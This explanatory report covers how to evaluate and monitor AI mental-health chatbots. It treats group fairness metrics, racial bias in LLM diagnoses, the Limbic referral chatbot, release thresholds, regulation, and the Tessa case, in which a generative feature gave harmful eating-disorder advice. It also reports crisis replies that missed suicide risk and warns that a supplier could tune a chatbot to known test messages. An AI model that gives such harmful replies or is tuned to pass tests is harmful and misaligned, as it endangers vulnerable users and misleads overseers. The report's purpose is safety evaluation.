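*Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of how LLMs handle crises, calls for reliable signposting to local services. An evaluator can check this by phoning every service the chatbot names, including at night and at weekends, and asking about the wait, the price, the languages spoken and who is eligible. Two weeks after a referral, the evaluator should also ask users whether they got help and, if not, what stopped them.

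### Checking errors by group

Suppose a university uses an AI tool to screen 1,000 students for depression. Of these students, 900 are native speakers of the tool's language and 100 are not. The tool labels 900 of the 1,000 students correctly, so its accuracy is 90%.

| | Native speakers | Second-language speakers | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 828 of 900 (92%) | 72 of 100 (72%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
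| Depressed students found | 162 of 180 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |
| False alarms among the others | 54 of 720 (8%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 70 of 800 (9%) |

The average mostly reflects the larger group. Even if the tool mislabelled all 100 second-language speakers, its overall accuracy would still be 83%. The worst result is that the tool misses 12 of the 20 depressed students in the smaller group, which the accuracy of 72% also doesn't show.

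*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* describes three definitions of fairness for such a tool. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. Equal opportunity requires the same recall in each group, and equalised odds requires the same false alarm rate as well. Demographic parity is a poor aim when depression is actually more common in one group, because the tool would have to miss some of that group's depressed members or wrongly flag people in the other group. Evaluators should therefore report recall and false alarm rates separately for each group.

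**Choosing the groups.** People who might use the tool should help choose the groups, since they may know of differences that standard categories miss. International students, for example, might point out that recent arrivals write very differently from students who came three years ago. Combinations of groups matter too. *Fairness analysis of machine learning predictions of aggression in acute psychiatric care* tested a model on records from 17,703 hospital patients. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.81, so it would rank a randomly chosen case with an aggressive incident as higher risk than one without an incident 81% of the time. But false alarms were more common for Black and Middle Eastern patients, men, people brought in by the police and those in unstable housing. Middle Eastern men had the highest false-alarm rate of any combination of ethnicity and gender.

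**Finding enough cases.** The 40% recall in the example comes from only 20 depressed students, so the true figure could be between about 19% and 64%. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, the university would need about 100 depressed second-language speakers, which means about 500 second-language speakers if one in five is depressed. It may have to recruit extra students from this group or pool data with other universities. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* used data on all children in Wales who had contact with social care, but many ethnic groups in the test set were still too small for reliable comparisons. The model correctly identified none of the Black children with a mental health diagnosis. Chance might explain that result, but more data is needed before anyone uses the model.

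If doctors overlook depression in one group, a tool that also overlooks it will look accurate when checked against their diagnoses. To catch this, an interviewer who doesn't know the tool's score should assess a sample from every group. Staff ratings can carry other assumptions. Psychiatric News (2024) reports that staff at a psychiatric hospital were more likely to consider patients a high risk for violence if they had arrived with the police. Some of those ratings may have been justified, but a model trained on them could learn to treat a police escort as a sign of danger.

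**Testing a correction.** Suppose the developers retrain the university's screener. It now finds 14 of the 20 depressed second-language speakers, but only 144 of the 180 depressed native speakers. The gap in recall has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 10, but the tool finds 158 depressed students in total, down from 170. Letting students answer in their first language might work better, because it could help second-language speakers without harming native speakers. In the tool for reframing negative thoughts, simpler wording helped teenagers without harming other users.

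Shipman and Ushakova (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies*, used records from 33,341 patients in England's public talking-therapy programme to predict who would recover or drop out. Their first models' recall differed by more than 40 percentage points between age groups and more than 30 between ethnic groups. Penalising such gaps during training reduced them by up to 84% for age and about 40% for ethnicity, with almost no loss of overall performance. That is encouraging, although a 30-point gap would still be 18 points after a 40% reduction. Before using the corrected model, a service should ask for each group's recall before and after the correction, to see whether the gap narrowed because recall rose in one group or fell in another.

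### Studies of race, language and culture

An easy way to test for bias is to change only the patient's described background. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, wrote 1,152 invented case descriptions and asked ten models from five companies for the most likely diagnosis. The descriptions varied the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. The models almost always diagnosed anorexia nervosa in clear cases of it, but in ambiguous cases their answers depended heavily on the patient's background.

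| Patient | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25% | 25% |
| Black | 16% | 62% |
| Latine | 7% | 71% |
| Asian | 46% | about 15% (calculated from the other rates) |

McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" than White patients to get a depression diagnosis. That number is an odds ratio. The rates in the table differ by a factor of 2.5, which is still large. The bias appeared in ambiguous cases, so an evaluator who tested only clear ones would have missed it. Nobody can say which diagnosis was right in an ambiguous case, but the same symptoms should not lead to different diagnoses because of a patient's race alone.

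In 720 answers about White women, the models never diagnosed depression, but they diagnosed it in about half of the White men. This result needs checking because such a complete split is surprising for ten models that agreed only moderately overall (kappa = 0.41). The case descriptions are public, so another team could check whether the clinical text was identical for every group. It could also repeat the test on current models, since the newest ones in the study were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

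Bias can also affect the treatment a model recommends. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) gave four LLMs ten psychiatric cases in which the patient's race was unstated, implied or explicitly African American. According to a summary, *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*, the models were more likely to propose inferior treatment when race was stated or implied, while their diagnoses showed less bias. With only ten cases and two raters, the study is too small to give precise rates. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, covers several studies that found racial bias in the older models GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and others that found little or none. Evaluators therefore need to test their own tool on the task it will perform.

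Safety results in English may not hold in other languages. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) tested six models on disclosures of a mental health crisis, and none met all five of its safety criteria. The tests were only in English, and the paper warns that the models could behave very differently in other languages. *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025) developed a safety test from crisis messages in Chinese, but the test scores only single replies.

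For detection, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested seven LLMs on posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. Results depended heavily on the model. On Bengali posts about depression, with no examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 score of 0.85 and the much smaller Ministral 8B had 0.36. Scores can't be compared directly between languages, because the posts came from eight different datasets and experts had labelled only four of them.

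The team also translated the posts into English and back, and reports that the loss in performance varied by language. Its tables don't support this for the two best models. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 on all eight datasets and Claude's by exactly 0.06. Translation errors are unlikely to lower scores equally in Thai and Spanish, so it is hard to rely on the translated results without seeing the raw outputs.

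Tools that don't use language can have similar problems. In an older study, *Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (2022), researchers predicted students' moods from phone data in eight countries, including the middle-income countries India, Mexico and China. Models trained without data from the individual student did poorly everywhere. The best result was an AUC of 0.62 in Mexico (0.5 is no better than chance). When training included some of each student's own data, single-country models reached 0.78 to 0.98, and a model covering all the countries reached 0.83. Models transferred better between European countries than between Asian ones, though some national samples were small. A company that has tested its tool in Europe should therefore test it again before selling it in India.

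### A self-referral chatbot in England

Waypoint Centre's *The use of artificial intelligence to identify patients’ mental health* (2026) notes that few studies examine how AI-supported assessment works in practice. One exception is an older study of Limbic Access, a chatbot from the company behind Limbic Care. People in England can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, the public programme for anxiety and depression. The chatbot appears on a local service's website, collects referral details and asks the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questions. The answers go into the patient's record before the first assessment.

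Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used ordinary web forms. They counted a total of about 129,400 referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The published version appeared in 2024, and The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* gives its main figures.

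| | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals before | 30,690 | 30,425 |
| Referrals after | 36,070 | 32,240 |
| Change, all patients | +17.5% (reported as 15%) | +6% |
| Change, Asian and Asian British patients | +39% | +8% |
| Change, Black and Black British patients | +40% | +4% |
| Change, non-binary patients | +179% | −5% |

The reported 15% seems to be the increase divided by the later total instead of the earlier one. If referrals to the chatbot services had grown by 6%, as they did at the comparison services, there would have been about 3,550 fewer over three months, or roughly 250 fewer per service. The rise among non-binary patients is hard to interpret without the number of people, because a small group can easily double or triple. The preprint had reported this rise as 235%.

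The increases among Asian and Black patients are probably more important. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users*, an older study from South London, found that Asian and Black African patients were less likely than White British patients to refer themselves rather than be referred by a family doctor. The chatbot may have made self-referral easier for some patients in these groups.

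However, services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may also have advertised more or reached out to local communities in the same months. A trial that introduced the chatbot to services in random order would give stronger evidence. The researchers also all worked for Limbic.

The reason for the increase is also uncertain. Habicht and colleagues used a classifier to sort 42,332 comments from patients who had completed a referral, and 89% were positive. Bisexual and gender minority patients were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human. But the comments exclude patients who gave up halfway. Sin (2024) also points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that the ordinary web form did not involve a human either.

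Sin also asks what happened to patients after the referral. Habicht and colleagues found no significant change in waiting times or in the share of patients who got an assessment. That is reassuring for the first three months, though a comparison of 14 pairs of services could miss a modest change. The preprint estimated that about 14,000 additional patients had "found their way into treatment", but the study counted referrals, not treatments. To show that the chatbot made care fairer, researchers would need to follow each group through assessment, treatment and recovery.

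### Testing fit with a service

**Workload.** A tool can save time on each patient and still leave staff with more work. Suppose each of the 250 extra referrals per service leads to an hour-long assessment. That adds about 250 hours every three months, or nearly 20 a week. The average chatbot service had about 2,580 referrals in that period, so the chatbot would have to save about six minutes per referral to offset the extra hours. Having patients complete questionnaires earlier might well save that much, but only for those who used the chatbot. Evaluators should measure the hours of everyone involved, including receptionists who correct contact details.

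**Staff trust.** A survey can show whether staff like a tool, but not whether they trust it when they should. *Improved Outcomes in Mental Healthcare Using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lustig, Hassan and colleagues, describes a Canadian hospital's plan to predict which discharged patients are at high risk and refer them to more intensive clinics. The hospital prefers models whose reasoning staff can follow, partly to encourage trust. But a plausible reason may persuade staff to accept a wrong prediction. The hospital could test this by showing clinicians correct and incorrect predictions, with and without reasons, and counting how often they accept each kind.

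**Response to alerts.** The counselling service could send 20 unannounced test alerts on different days and nights, record how long staff take to call the number given, and ask them what they would have done next. Even if staff respond to all 20 in time, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%, so the service should keep testing. It should also check responses to real alerts, since staff who have dealt with 50 false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alert.

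**Over-reliance.** Counsellors judge 40 practice cases alone before seeing the tool's advice, which is deliberately wrong in ten of them. The evaluator counts how often counsellors correct a mistake after seeing the advice and how often they abandon a right answer. A counsellor who corrects six mistakes and makes four new ones gets two more cases right overall, but the tool may still be unacceptable if two of the new mistakes are missed suicide risks.

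**Loss of skill.** Staff may lose skills gradually, so a single test at the start can't detect the loss. The service could have counsellors assess cases unaided before the tool is introduced and again after six and twelve months, and compare their scores with those of counsellors at a service that doesn't use it. New counsellors need particular attention because they may never learn to assess cases without the tool. If scores fall, the service could set aside some cases each week for counsellors to assess unaided.

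### Imperfect tools for people with no other care

Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries, get minimally adequate treatment. Most of the others couldn't realistically see a good therapist instead of using a chatbot. Requiring a chatbot to match a therapist before anyone may use it could deny them a modest benefit in the meantime.

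The opposing argument is that this sets a lower standard for people who are already badly served. They may get a tool that nobody has tested in their language, with no clinician to notice its mistakes. A government could also use the chatbot to justify not hiring therapists. And the people with the least access to care often can't use an online tool. Sin mentions people who lack the skills or means to use the internet, and people with more severe symptoms.

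A tool's effect depends largely on whether it adds to care or replaces it. Suppose that, out of 100 people with depression, 20 would recover within three months without help, 30 with a chatbot and 50 with a therapist. In a district with no therapists, the chatbot would lead to ten more recoveries. If the health service used it to replace therapists, there would be 20 fewer. Evaluators can check this by tracking the number of therapists, appointments and referrals after the chatbot arrives. They should also find out what support people relied on before, because those recorded as having "no other care" may have had help from a grandmother, a religious leader or a community health worker.

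Lack of other care is a convincing reason to accept a smaller benefit from a tool, but a much weaker reason to accept more danger. A therapist may notice that a chatbot has encouraged a delusion or missed a suicide plan, but a person with nobody else depends entirely on the chatbot's reply. For people without other care, a reasonable standard could therefore be that a tool improves symptoms more than whatever they have now and meets at least the same safety requirements as a tool for a well-staffed clinic. Its developer would have to test it with those people, in their own language, and find a source of urgent human help that they can reach. Where no such help exists, even a safe chatbot can't provide it, and the developer should say so plainly to users and to whoever is paying for the tool.

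## Deciding on release and monitoring the tool afterwards

The results of an evaluation rarely all point the same way. Suppose the university counselling service gets these results for Lantern, its invented chatbot:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Trial | Depression scores fall 2 points further with Lantern than with the self-help website |
| Student ratings | 80% would recommend it |
| Privacy | Students can delete their data |
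| Second-language speakers | Benefit uncertain, with only 30 in the trial |
| Crisis test | 297 of 300 replies recognise the risk |

Three replies to messages about suicide missed the danger, and the service had decided beforehand to accept no such failures. It therefore doesn't release this version, even though the trial went well and the results would look good if averaged into one grade.

### Minimum conditions and limited release

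A minimum condition is a requirement that good results elsewhere can't offset. Lantern's conditions should cover crisis replies, dangerous advice, privacy and a way to reach a person. The list has to stay short. If a good tool had a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions, it would have only a 36% chance of meeting them all, and the service would probably start making exceptions. The service can weigh other factors, such as cost and convenience, against one another.

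If the supplier fixes the fault, the service should retest Lantern with new messages. A supplier that has seen the three failed messages could correct those replies and leave the underlying problem in place.

| Decision | Evidence | What happens to Lantern |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | It fails a minimum condition, or costs more than the website and helps no more | The service keeps the website and tells the supplier why |
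| Limited release | It meets every minimum condition, but evidence of benefit is thin or missing for some groups | Up to 200 students on the waiting list use it for one term, and a counsellor reads flagged conversations every day |
| Wider release | A trial shows a benefit, and the limited release reveals no new pattern of harm | All adult students on the waiting list can use it, with continued monitoring |

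**Claims.** If depression scores fell in the trial but anxiety scores didn't, the supplier can no longer say that Lantern "reduces anxiety and depression". Students also need to know what they are using. In November 2025, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, discussed labels for AI therapy tools. According to the FDA's official summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), they wanted labels to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to explain the tool's limits, costs, data use and crisis procedures. They also wanted a warning about excessive use.

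**Users.** SonderMind, a US company, advises people not to use its anxiety and depression app if they are suicidal, manic or psychotic or have post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reports. Sign-up questions can exclude people who already have one of these problems, but not a student who becomes suicidal in the third week. Lantern therefore needs a way to hand over students who no longer meet its criteria for use.

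**Responsibility.** One named counsellor should be able to switch Lantern off at any hour without asking the supplier, and a deputy should cover nights and holidays. The contract should also settle who is liable for harm. When a member of the FDA's committee asked whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible, the speakers had no settled answer. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, said the developer should be mainly responsible if the tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily pointed out that liability usually falls on the organisation that deploys a tool.

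### How many clean tests rule out a rare harm

Suppose testers run 1,000 conversations that are representative of real use and find no harmful reply. If a share p of all conversations contains one, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

For a test of 1,000 conversations, the upper limit on the rate of harmful conversations is about 0.3%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out 600 harmful conversations in 200,000.

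| Clean test conversations | Highest rate still plausible | Harmful conversations in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 2 |

The formula rests on several assumptions, and the limit gets worse if any of them is wrong:

- **The test conversations resemble real ones.** A thousand polite messages from testers reveal little about a frightened student at three in the morning.
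- **The conversations are independent.** If testers run 100 user profiles ten times each, and the runs of a profile always turn out alike, the test is worth only 100 conversations and the limit is 3%.
- **The judge notices every harmful reply.** If it misses one in five, the limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.38%, or 750 conversations in 200,000.
- **The chatbot stays the same.** An update can change the rate overnight.

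A single failure in n conversations also raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would then take about 470,000 conversations instead of 300,000. Reviewing even 300,000 conversations at five minutes each would take a clinician 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

Testers need far fewer conversations if they concentrate on the kinds where serious harm is most likely. Suppose one conversation in 500 involves a suicidal student. To keep harm from these conversations below 1 in 100,000 overall, Lantern must fail in fewer than 0.5% of them, and 600 crisis conversations without a failure would be enough to show that. The calculation requires a good estimate of how common such conversations are, and it covers no other harm. A crisis test would not reveal, for instance, that Lantern gives a diet plan to a student who hasn't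 mentioned their eating disorder.

Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations may be too high for some harms, because a chatbot with a billion conversations would have 10,000 harmful ones. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a test of five general-purpose models in which researchers found that harmful replies to people in crisis were rare, but more common in some models and types of crisis than in others. Those researchers argue that evaluators should judge safety by these rare failures rather than by average performance.

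### Tessa, a chatbot that changed after the study

Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), changed after researchers had studied it.

*NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* describes a 2021 paper on a study of more than 700 volunteers, in which the chatbot Tessa appeared to reduce the onset of eating disorders, at least in the short term. The version in the study could only choose from a limited number of prewritten replies, according to the public radio station WYSU (2023). In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. Yet in 2023 a NEDA spokesperson still described Tessa to the news site Motherboard as "a rule-based, guided conversation", according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

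Users then posted examples of Tessa's replies that seemed to promote disordered eating. NEDA published a statement on 30 May 2023 and took Tessa off its website, according to New England Psychologist's *An AI chatbot for eating disorders gives harmful responses* (2023).

The spokesperson said the testing took place between November 2021 and 2023, which doesn't fit a paper from 2021. But the claim that the testing came before the generative feature is well supported. A leader of the research team said that the tested version was scripted, and Cass's chief executive said that the generative feature came in 2022.

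NEDA and Cass disagree about who approved the change. Futurism reports that NEDA's chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that Cass had neither consulted NEDA nor obtained its authorisation. Cass's chief executive said the change was part of NEDA's contract, according to Michigan Public (2023). Both could be partly right, since a contract can allow upgrades that a customer never notices.

NEDA could have caught the change with a simple program that compared each of Tessa's replies with the approved list. The first reply not on the list would have shown that Tessa was no longer the chatbot in the study.

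### Monitoring after release

**Versions.** Lantern composes a new reply each time, so the service can't check its replies against a list. It has to record everything that shapes them, not just the model. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe chatbots that combine a language model with a library of approved material, content filters and a separate crisis detector. One bypassed ChatGPT when it detected talk of suicide or self-harm and showed prewritten text with crisis lines instead. A small change to that detector could be more dangerous than a new model, because users in crisis might no longer see the prewritten text.

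The log should therefore list the model, the instructions, the library, the filters and the crisis detector, with the date of every change. Golden and Aboujaoude note that companies often update closed models without notice, while a service that runs an open model itself can keep using the same version. If Lantern's supplier can't promise to announce changes, the service should repeat a short crisis test every week.

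The service should retest Lantern after release. CHAI, whose metrics include several for use at this stage, suggests grouping crisis messages that have the same meaning but different wording, then checking whether the replies give the same safety guidance. A test with only one wording could miss that a chatbot responds well to "I want to die" but not to "I don't want to wake up". The service should also keep some test messages secret from the supplier, so that it can't tune Lantern to them.

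Staff should first record all adverse events, whatever the cause. If they leave out those the chatbot doesn't seem to have caused, they may miss a pattern.

| Event | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Serious event | Death, suicide attempt or emergency admission within 30 days of using Lantern | The named counsellor reads the conversations within 24 hours and pauses Lantern if a reply may have contributed |
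| Dangerous reply | A reply that could credibly lead to death or serious injury, even if nobody was hurt | Lantern stays off until the supplier has fixed the fault and it passes the safety tests again |
| Deterioration | A rise of 5 points or more on the PHQ-9 | A counsellor phones the student |
| Possible dependence | The student can't cut down, or avoids people in favour of Lantern | A counsellor offers an appointment |

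**Thresholds.** Some students will report self-harm even if Lantern is harmless. Suppose 2% of comparable students report new self-harm each month. Among 500 users, the service would expect about ten reports a month. If the reports are independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more in about one month in 20, and 20 or more in about one month in 290. The service could review all the cases if it received 16 reports in a month, and stop enrolling students if it received 20. If it withdrew Lantern the first time it received 16 reports in a month, it would have about a 45% chance of withdrawing a harmless chatbot within a year.

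Students should be able to report a problem in the chat, by phone or through a friend, and counsellors need a route of their own. Otherwise, a month with no reports may only mean that nobody knew where to send them. Golden and Aboujaoude call routine adverse event reporting a scalable substitute for the clinical supervision in the Therabot trial. But it can replace only part of that supervision, because reports arrive too late to help the person who was harmed. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that his team monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary.

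**Independent access.** At the same meeting, two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require companies to provide an interface that lets independent researchers, clinicians and patients run their own tests, including simulated crises. Jacobson preferred to have developers test their own tools continuously and the FDA audit how they do it. An audit is cheaper, but it depends on the company choosing tests that could embarrass it. The contract for Lantern should let an outside researcher run tests, see anonymised incident records, and publish the results without the supplier's permission.

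**Withdrawal.** Some students will depend on Lantern by the time the service decides to withdraw it. Before then, a counsellor should phone those at high risk, and every user should get the phone numbers of people they can talk to. If a dangerous reply forces an immediate shutdown, the calls should start the same day. The service also needs to keep the relevant conversations, or nobody will be able to work out what went wrong.

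### What companies publish about their testing

Companies publish more than they used to, but outsiders often can't check the part that matters most.

| What companies have published | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis | How often its classifiers raise false alarms or miss someone |
| OpenAI's MentalHealthBench, a benchmark that scores single replies | How ChatGPT responds to real users after months of conversation |
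| Spring Health's test conversations, clinicians' ratings and code for VERA-MH, its suicide risk test | How another company's chatbot scores, unless that company shares the result or provides access |
| Principles for safe AI from Headspace and Lyra Health, which both offer AI mental health tools | Whether the companies follow them |

OpenAI estimates, for example, that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If its classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users without such signs, that would add about 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, or some 800,000 people a week. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors, but nobody outside the company can tell. The estimate also doesn't show how many users in crisis got a dangerous reply, which is what an evaluator would most like to know.

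Golden and Aboujaoude point out that companies report on their own principles and nobody can enforce them. They still see some value in the principles, because the public can compare a company's conduct with what it promised. Buyers have more leverage, and CHAI suggests that employers and health plans ask suppliers for their VERA-MH scores and include questions based on the test in their tenders. Buyers should also ask for the date and version, since without them a score could belong to a model the supplier has already replaced.

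Companies have given access to some outside researchers, such as Transluce, but the companies can decide who gets it, so this isn't a substitute for a general right to test.

### What authorities require

The FDA's advisory meeting on 6 November 2025 dealt only with generative AI whose makers intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent mental health conditions. The chair explicitly excluded broadly available tools. The committee considered several hypothetical products.

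| Product | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| Prescription therapy for adults with major depression | It could widen access, but needs trials with better comparisons than a waiting list, measures of daily functioning and counts of missed safety events |
| The same therapy without a prescription, for people with a diagnosis | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
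| A tool that diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Much riskier, because current AI can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal thoughts |
| A tool that does so for several conditions | The highest risk of all |
| Prescription therapy for people aged 21 or under | It needs large trials in that age group and continuous clinical oversight |

These views are non-binding advice. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. Golden and Aboujaoude write that none had a mental health indication. That seems too broad, because the FDA's summary mentions authorised aids for diagnosing autism and assessing ADHD.

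Weeks after the meeting, the FDA cleared its first device in which patients talk to an LLM, a tool for managing insulin. *Science & Tech Spotlight*, published by the US Government Accountability Office on 20 November 2026, reports that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that allows a faster review, but the designation doesn't guarantee authorisation.

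In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate generative AI in medical devices. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

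The FDA is already trying this on a small scale in a pilot called TEMPO. Selected companies can offer devices to patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, without first getting authorisation. In return, they collect and report data on how patients do. Limbic and SonderMind are taking part with tools for anxiety and depression. The FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for the uses in the pilot, according to its *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), but buyers could easily mistake selection for approval.

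Whether a product counts as a medical device in the United Kingdom depends largely on the purpose its maker states. Golden and Aboujaoude report that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is adapting its rules on medical software to AI and has published joint principles for machine learning with the FDA and Health Canada. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic was the first company to have a mental health AI product certified in the UK as a Class IIa device, the second lowest of four risk classes. A certificate doesn't show that a product works better than a cheaper alternative. In Limbic's own US trial, its therapy app did not clearly reduce symptoms more than a digital workbook did.

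**US states.** Golden and Aboujaoude summarised the state laws in October 2026.

| Main requirement | States |
|---|---|
| AI systems may not deliver therapy | Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Maine |
| Mental health chatbots must disclose certain information and protect privacy | Utah |
| Operators must detect crises and refer users to help | California, New York |

A service should have a lawyer read the current law before release, because definitions and exemptions determine what a ban on AI therapy covers. For example, in Limbic's new US service, an AI voice agent conducts the therapy sessions while a clinician remains responsible for the patient. Whether that counts as an AI delivering therapy depends on the wording of each law.

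Many of the state laws don't cover general-purpose chatbots that people use for support, and neither do the FDA's meeting and pilot. A company that advertises a treatment for depression may have to run trials that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot might not need to run, even if the chatbot has the same conversation. This gives developers a reason to avoid medical claims. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, a US non-profit, told the FDA's committee that the distinction between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. A speaker from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness app Ash, argued that existing FDA rules deal with the major risks of such apps.

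### Strict evidence or supervised early access

Those who want strict evidence before release argue that problems are hard to fix once a product is on the market. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a US consumer group, told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. He wanted the agency to examine how a model's behaviour might change over time before it authorised the product. He also warned that a company could use an authorisation to shield itself from people its product had harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor tools that change constantly, and called for randomised trials. She also thought that people who avoid therapy were unlikely to heed a warning to seek it.

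Supporters of early access point to the people who go without care in the meantime. Jacobson argued that many already use unregulated chatbots, so delaying purpose-built tools doesn't keep them away from AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Jacobson has co-founded a company to sell Therabot and the Chamber represents device manufacturers, so both have an interest in faster release. The argument about untreated patients may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to ask who will collect the evidence once patients have access.

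Limbic's service in the TEMPO pilot, Unpacked, is an example of supervised early access. Patients with depression or anxiety have 20-minute therapy sessions by phone with a voice agent. Clinicians review patients' progress and session content, receive safety alerts in real time, and can take over. The service excludes people with several conditions and those who don't speak English. *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, adds that the FDA will select only devices that pose no serious risk, and that patients in the pilot must give enhanced consent.

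The supervision could weaken as the service grows. Limbic's chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the approach massively increases the number of patients the company can support. If one clinician supervised 200 patients who each had one session a week, the sessions would total about 67 hours a week. Just reading the transcripts, at 12 minutes each, would take around 40 hours. The clinician would have to rely on alerts, and therefore on the software that produces them. A regulator could set a maximum number of patients per clinician and require random checks of sessions without an alert.

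The pilot's data may also be hard to interpret because, without a comparison group, falling symptom scores in Unpacked's patients would not show that the tool works. Limbic treats the patients and collects the data, and Medicare's payment model for the pilot rewards better outcomes, so an outside body should collect or audit the scores. If more patients apply than the service can take at once, it could randomly choose who starts now and who starts in three months. This would not lengthen waits overall and would give researchers a fair comparison.

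Early access on these terms is reasonable for adults who would otherwise wait for care, as long as the tool has passed its safety tests and a clinician can step in quickly. This arrangement would suit Lantern's limited release. The case for early access is much weaker for tools that work without supervision, diagnose people by themselves or treat children, because a dangerous reply may go unnoticed until it is too late. Developers of these tools should have to produce the trial results before release.
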